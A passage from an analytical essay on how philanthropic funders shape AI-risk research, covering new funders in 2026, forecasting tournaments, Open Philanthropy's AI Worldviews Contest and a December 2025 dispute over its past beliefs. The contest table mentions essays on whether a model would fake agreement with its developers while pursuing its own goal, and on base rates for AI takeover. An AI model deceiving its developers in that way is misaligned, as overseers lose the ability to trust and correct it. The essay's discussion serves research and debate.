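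BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* reports that over half of the $5.5 billion the Gates Foundation gave WHO between 2000 and 2024 went to polio and vaccine projects, and little went to other problems WHO considered important. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* found that the foundation's grants had aligned some of Europe's leading public health research institutions with its agenda. Weisz (2025), in *The World Health Organization and the Struggle to Coordinate Global Health Research*, concluded that richer organisations had reshaped research in ways that did not necessarily match WHO's aims. None of the three treats this as proof that studies reached false results. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* goes further. It accuses an alliance of cervical cancer researchers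 of persistently biased cost studies and links the problem to the foundation's approach, but it also advocates the Pap smear, which competes with the methods those studies favoured.

### Whether the new money is independent

New funders can reduce dependence by bringing money from a different donor, having different people choose the grants, or starting from a different view of the danger. The money arriving in 2026 adds more variety in donors and grantmakers than in views of the danger.

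Longview advises wealthy donors and has its own staff. It also runs a fund for work on digital minds, which Good Ventures stopped funding for 16 months. Longview can therefore consider researchers and some questions that Coefficient Giving has rejected. But it shares Coefficient Giving's premise that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it was one of the funders that turned down the Center for AI Policy.

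Lightcone Commons is almost the reverse, because it puts different people in charge of existing donors' money. Habryka, its founder, has criticised Open Philanthropy more harshly than almost anyone else has, and Moskovitz, whom he has also criticised, is one of its donors. It uses the S-process and plans four rounds a year, which should shorten waits like the one that hurt Green-Lowe's group. Someone who has fallen out with Coefficient Giving over strategy or manners could reasonably hope for support there, but someone who thinks AI risk is small would probably find the evaluators no more sympathetic.

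The OpenAI Foundation has the most independent source of money but also the most obvious conflict of interest. Its expected $250 million would be a real alternative for researchers in biosecurity, cybersecurity or model safety, though less so for anyone whose findings might hurt OpenAI. It had about two staff for this work in the summer of 2026, so it may rely on outside advisers, and most experienced advisers come from the group that already advises the other funders.

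Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually be much larger than all of these. If the donors choose their own advisers, the field's index could fall sharply. If most of the money passes through Coefficient Giving, as Smith expects much of it to, there will be more donors but hardly any more people making decisions. These donors also own shares in Anthropic and have spent years around colleagues who take the danger seriously, so they may be less willing to fund criticism of the company than research that supports its view of the risk.

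The overlap between funders' grantees is one way to check how independent the funders are of each other. Luke Muehlhauser said in 2026 that many grantees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round had previously received money from Coefficient Giving, and that Coefficient was happy to fund them generously. He also said that money from other sources was scarcer than his own. A second funder with the same tastes is still valuable to a grantee who wants to diversify, because the grantee would lose less by falling out with the first.

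Researchers who doubt that AI is very dangerous gain much less. Their best prospect in the table may be Schmidt Sciences, which funds mostly academic researchers and spends more of its AI money on useful applications and faster progress than on safety. Its people may weigh the danger differently than other funders do. It expects to give $20 million for AI safety in 2026, about 1% of the total.

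## When funded work disagreed with the funder

Researchers who shade their work to please a funder would rarely publish results that contradict the funder's views. Several projects that Open Philanthropy paid for or rewarded did contradict what its staff believed about AI. How to interpret each case depends on when the money arrived and what the staff believed at the time, so the comparison has to start from dated statements of their views.

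### What Open Philanthropy believed, and when

Open Philanthropy's staff published differing estimates under their own names. Most concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the organisation's best-known forecast, took this to mean software that would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, compared with 2–3% now, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

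| Date | Who | Arrival of very advanced AI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Holden Karnofsky | Over 10% chance within 20 years | |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Even odds by about 2050 | |
| 2021 | Joe Carlsmith | | About 5% |
| November 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 | |
| August 2022 | Karnofsky | | Little sympathy for anyone sure it was under 10% or over 90% |
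| March 2023 | Judges of an essay contest | 10–45% by 2043 | 5–50%, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 |

Many of these figures came up again in December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked insiders to refute his account of what the funder had believed. He posted it on two forums. In the longer discussion, on LessWrong, one commenter agreed that if Open Philanthropy had to be assigned a single view in about 2020, it would be a median of 30 years and a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin", but added that this left out a great deal of detail. The commenter, almost certainly Rohin Shah, had worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a grantee.

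By that standard, the funder was far more worried than most people but far less so than Yudkowsky. Its private timelines may have been shorter than its published ones. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. Another participant described a confidential 2018 talk by two people whom he thought the funder treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept quiet because they feared that others would rush into AI without worrying about the danger. Grantees who inferred the funder's view from its reports could therefore have thought its timelines were longer than they were.

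### Forecasters who saw little danger

The most striking disagreement came from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated the risk from threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

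In the results the institute published in July 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' figure was less than a twentieth of the 10% that Shah ascribed to Open Philanthropy. The 10% was for "utter ruin", which could include outcomes in which some people survive, but that can't explain such a large difference.

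Schukraft (2023) wrote in a footnote to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy had not provided any funding specifically for the tournament. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute worth $6.3 million over three years. In September 2023 it awarded a $75,000 prize, calling the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

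The forecasts are poor evidence about renewal pressure because participants made them before the grants. The written report is better evidence because the institute had a large grant from a worried funder when it published numbers that made the worry look exaggerated. The funder then gave the institute a prize. However, 169 people knew what they had predicted, so the institute could have slanted how it presented the figures but could hardly have changed them.

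If Open Philanthropy's staff already knew the results when they recommended the grants, the decision is also some evidence that they didn't select grantees for their conclusions. But the institute collects other people's opinions, so funding it is a weaker sign of openness than funding a sceptic's own research would be.

In a second study, in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI was an existential threat and 11 who were worried about it. This time Open Philanthropy paid. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters, and the worried group consisted of experts suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism. At the end, the doubters' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 0.1%, while the worried group's was about 20%. Funding from a worried funder had not moved the doubters toward its view. But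 they were in a short study and did not depend on the funder for a living, so the result is weak evidence of what a researcher would do if her salary were at stake. The funder's influence was on who took part, since its staff helped pick the worried group.

The institute's more recent forecasts also put artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than many people in AI safety expect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median arrival date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Karnofsky, by contrast, now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%.

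Three-year grants that began in December 2022 would have run out around the end of 2025. An institute worried about renewal would have had most reason to move its forecasts toward the funder's around then, but the institute published forecasts of slow progress a few months later. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Readers can check those results themselves, though a suspicious reader could call the statement a concession to the funder.

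In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools.

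The trial is less useful than the tournament for judging Coefficient Giving, because METR is funded by donations that include a large gift through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists, and because a slowdown among 16 programmers doesn't contradict any of the estimates in the table. The trial does bear on whether donor-funded groups publish results that make AI look less impressive. METR also measured how long a task AI can complete, and people often cite those measurements as evidence for short timelines. An organisation that wanted only to raise alarm about AI would have been tempted not to publish the trial.

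### A contest for critics

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy announced an AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes for essays that could change its mind on one of two questions (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). One was the probability that someone would develop AGI by the start of 2043. The other was the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. The contest directly addressed how large and how near the danger is, which the funder's later call for technical research barely did.

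The contest drew 135 entries, and six won.

| Prize | Author | What the essay argued |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Investors who expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction would save less, which would raise interest rates. Rates were low, so markets did not expect either within 30 years. |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour. |
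| $37,500 | David Wheaton | A model is less than 1% likely, by default, to fake agreement with its developers while it pursues a goal of its own. |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Forecasters can get a starting estimate of an AI takeover from how often comparable events have happened. |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | An AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential threat. |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Once a forecaster allows for uncertainty about each step toward catastrophe, most plausible worlds turn out to be fairly safe. |

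Yudkowsky later claimed that the contest had "predictably" given all the money to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. The list of winners mostly supports this. The interest-rate essay argued for longer timelines, the other five gave reasons to expect less danger, and nobody won for arguing that AI would come sooner or do more harm. The separate prize for the tournament followed the same pattern. Schukraft wrote that it shouldn't be surprising if the winners were "more skeptical of AI risks than we are", since he and his colleagues had been looking for the best challenges to their view.

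That explanation doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. A challenge to someone who puts the risk at 10% could just as well come from someone who puts it at 90%, but Schukraft seems to have assumed it would come from someone with a lower estimate.

The result might also reflect who entered. If 80% of the entries leaned toward reassurance and the judges ignored direction, all six winners would lean that way about 26% of the time, compared with less than 2% if only half the entries did. Nobody has published a count of entries by direction. A commenter singled out one entry that argued the other way, Marius Hobbhahn's essay on why timelines should be shorter than Cotra's. Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but did not think to submit it, and regretted this after seeing who had won.

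Several readers doubted that the winners were the strongest critics available. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argued that news of transformative AI could make people more eager to invest, which would increase the supply of savings and lower interest rates. In that case, low rates would not show what investors expected. Others pointed out that Bates had combined forecasts with a geometric average of the odds, which gives low estimates a lot of weight. They added that the ordinary average of his probabilities was 9.7%, close to the figure Shah attributed to the funder. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric average as the better method for predicting complex events but objected to Bates's assumption that the steps were independent. The judges rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion that the judges themselves rejected.

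The contest counts against a simple form of renewal pressure, in which a funder punishes anyone who says the danger is small, because Open Philanthropy advertised for such people and paid them. But an entrant's incentive is the reverse of a grantee's. Entrants win by disagreeing, and those who lose give up only the time they spent writing. The essays therefore can't show that someone on a renewable grant feels equally free to disagree.

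The contest is even weaker evidence against tilt from selection or question choice, because a prize pays for a finished essay, whereas a grant pays for the next several years of work. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records a single payment in August 2023. Including the institute's prize, the funder spent $300,000 on challenges to its view, less than 1% of what it spent on technical safety research and related work the following year.

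The essays may not have changed the funder's mind. When a reader asked, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who had been judges. Mowshowitz complained that outsiders couldn't tell which arguments had persuaded the judges, so almost nobody would know what to do with the result. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter who thought several winning essays were weak, worried instead that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's taste and add the essays to reading lists. If he was right, even a contest designed to bring in disagreement could spread the funder's judgement.

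### The dispute of December 2025

Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long and its risk estimates too low, and that these beliefs had controlled its funding and crowded out sounder ones in public debate. He said its staff had told him in person that the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI, the institute he founded, should address the reports' premises if it wanted money.

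If he remembers correctly, this is an unusually direct case of a funder telling an applicant what to argue with, though he is recalling it as someone whose institute got less than it wanted. Another participant wrote that Open Philanthropy, in its own report on an early grant to MIRI, gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and explained that staff had chosen the bottom partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. Academics the staff consulted had supposedly dismissed MIRI as cranks. That would also be grantee selection, but against the people who were most alarmed about AI risk.

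Yudkowsky said that refuting him would require cases from before ChatGPT in which people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had decided where substantial money went, or in which the organisation had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that it tolerated dissent or invited dissenters to speak would not count. He compared the cautious public estimates to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers there is a 10% chance it will go down within a week.

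The most direct reply to this test came from Buck Shlegeris. He runs Redwood Research, one of the funder's largest grantees, so he has a stake in the funder's reputation. He wrote that many of the funder's staff thought the risk was above 10% and the median timeline under 30 years. More importantly, he said, staff believed their money could do more good if AI came soon and was dangerous, so they aimed at that possibility even when they thought it less likely. His sense was that most of the AI safety funding went to work on such scenarios. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason for giving the subject so much priority.

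Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive within 15 years and an 80% chance that it will arrive later. Suppose also that a dollar spent now does ten units of good if AI arrives early, because little time remains for anyone else to help, and one unit if it arrives later. The expected benefit is 2 units from the early case (0.2 × 10) and 0.8 from the late case (0.8 × 1), so the funder should design its grants mainly for the early case, even though it thinks the late case is four times as likely.

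The writer, apparently Karnofsky because he describes overseeing the AI work from 2016 to 2022, gave much the same defence. He said he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He accepted that his timelines may have been bad, but argued that someone can make good decisions with mediocre predictions. He thought people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, or for staff to spend as fast as they could, and that following their advice would often have made things worse.

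If Shlegeris and Karnofsky are right, the funder's median forecast did not control its grants. But in answering the charge of false reassurance, they also admit that the research favoured some questions over others. A literature written mainly for the scenario in which AI is near and dangerous will over-represent that scenario, even compared with the funder's own beliefs. A reader who takes it as a fair sample of the possibilities will end up more worried than the people who paid for it.

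Yudkowsky had also asked for examples of Open Philanthropy promoting shorter timelines. Shah pointed to a report by Tom Davidson, then on its staff, on how quickly AI might improve once it started to speed up AI research. The report implied significantly earlier dates than Cotra's. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out, which could suggest that staff had been waiting until the idea was respectable. A participant who had worked on the model replied that it existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially final well before ChatGPT. That supports the claim that staff disagreed, but not the claim that the organisation backed the shorter estimate before the public did.

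Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists in Oxford, in his charge. Toby Ord, a philosopher, replied with forecasts from his time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded. In 2017 he had asked colleagues to draw their probabilities for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's answers. The eight median dates he listed were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. Most of these researchers already expected AGI much sooner than 2050, the median Open Philanthropy published three years later, so they can't have been copying Cotra's report. Ord's list doesn't show whether they later moved toward it.

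Shah also said that while he was at CHAI, he and his colleagues asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their view on some question. The staff member refused, saying that grantees might overfit to the answer. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group had strong opinions of its own. His story is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling MIRI which premises to address, but both could be true. Different staff may have behaved differently, and a grantee who already has money is in a different position from an organisation asking for more.

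Shah allowed that researchers might have conformed anyway. He thought that communities that deferred to Open Philanthropy did so mostly because it had a reputation for thinking well, and that people in Yudkowsky's circle deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason. Yudkowsky, the funder's harshest critic on this subject, blamed a combination of selection effects and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but said he had no particular estimate of how much each contributed. The comparison tests should separate these two mechanisms.

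Some participants thought it was too early to say the beliefs were wrong. The commenter titotal pointed out that nobody can yet tell whether estimates of AGI or catastrophe were bad, because neither has happened. Barnett wrote that 2050 was still a reasonable median for Cotra's demanding definition, and that his own median was about 2045. Another participant noted that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and estimated that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would beat Cotra's only if AI able to destroy humanity arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky answered that his reply to Cotra had really been that nobody knew.

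Cotra's method shows why such disagreements last. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and when developers could afford it. Her estimates of the computation required in 2020 ranged from about 10²⁸ operations, by analogy with what a human brain does over a lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, by analogy with all of animal evolution. If better algorithms halved the requirement every three years and nothing else changed, each factor of ten in the 2020 estimate would move the date by about ten years. Cheaper chips and larger budgets would shorten that delay but not remove it.

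Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky argued that a method that can give 2030 or 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think. The episode shows that a funder's own tool can help its critics, and that a forecast leaves a lot of room for judgement. Selection and pressure could most easily affect those judgements without anyone falsifying anything.

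### Forecasters who might have wanted to please

As an example of grantees telling a funder what it wanted to hear, Yudkowsky said that a grantmaker could hire superforecasters and get back a 1% probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

A participant who doubted that funding had tilted the forecasts noted that superforecasters had expected slower progress than Open Philanthropy did. Cotra's 2020 report predicted that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Their numbers should have been much higher if they had wanted to please the funder, or if it had picked forecasters who agreed with it. The participant thought a simpler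 explanation was that most of the world, including superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI.

The same person questioned the 1% figure. If it came from the 2022 tournament, it was wrong, because the superforecasters there had given at least a 5% chance of a gold medal by 2025. Open Philanthropy also said it had not hired them for the tournament.

Yudkowsky answered that the funder might secretly have wanted forecasters to be more sceptical than itself, so that it would look daring without being told it was too calm. He thought that people who sell forecasts could have sensed this, just as he thought the contest's outcome was predictable. The other participant replied that one could as easily argue that the funder would want forecasters with more extreme views, to make its own seem moderate.

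That exchange shows why the accusation is hard to test. If slow forecasts please the funder by making it look bold and fast forecasts please it by agreeing, no forecast could count against the theory. The theory would be testable only if its proponents specified the funder's hidden preference before the forecasts came in. Yudkowsky did give some ground, writing that he should move somewhat toward thinking that the superforecasters had honestly produced a terrible report.

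Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist and former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, corrected the other participant, who had cited Steinhardt's forecasting project as an example that the funder had probably not paid for. Open Philanthropy had funded it, and Steinhardt guessed that the main effect of the funding was that he chose one forecasting company, Hypermind, over another, Good Judgment. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, as did some AI-focused forecasters he used as a check.

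Steinhardt's case is better evidence against pressure than the tournament, because the money came before the forecasts and the forecasts were still slower than the funder expected. However, forecasters whose accuracy will soon become public have a strong reason to be honest that a researcher writing about 2070 lacks. The case also shows a risk in relying only on Open Philanthropy's grants database, since a study that did so would have classed the forecasts as independent. The other participant had searched the published grants for the project and found nothing, and Steinhardt guessed that this was because the funder had paid Hypermind directly.

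### Which way the tilt runs

Critics usually suspect cause funders of making AI look more dangerous than it is, but Yudkowsky believes that the largest one made it look less dangerous. Both complaints could be accurate about the same funder, because the people making them have different ideas of what the field would have said without its money.

Suppose, in the shading formula, that the funder puts the risk at 10% and everyone gives the funder's view a quarter as much weight as their own. A forecaster who honestly believes 0.4% will publish about 2.3%, and a researcher who believes 90% will publish 74%. Their friends will notice pressure in opposite directions, toward alarm for the forecaster and toward calm for the researcher. In a field with 95 people like the forecaster and five like the researcher, the average published estimate rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. If the split is 70 to 30, the average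 falls from 27.3% to 23.8%. The average rises when the field's honest average is below the funder's estimate and falls when it is above, so the direction of the tilt depends on whom one counts as part of the field.

Grantee selection can also exclude people at both extremes. A funder with moderate views on AI risk may find a superforecaster too dismissive to fund and MIRI too extreme to be associated with. If it passed over equal numbers on each side, its grantees' average view might match the field's while the range of their views narrowed. Comparing averages would then show no tilt, but readers would see more agreement than there is in the field.

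Yudkowsky's complaint about the funder's timelines is mainly about error, not tilt. Shah recalled that between 2016 and 2020 the vast majority of people, judging by what they said and did, thought AGI was a long way off. If that was the neutral starting point, then a funder that spent heavily on the possibility of AI within 20 years pulled research toward shorter timelines, even though its own median now looks too long to many of its current and former staff. Karnofsky's timelines are much shorter now than when he ran the AI programme, but he would set the top of his range for the risk lower than he did then, perhaps at 50%. If his present views are right, the funder he led expected AI too late and set the upper end of its range for the risk too high.
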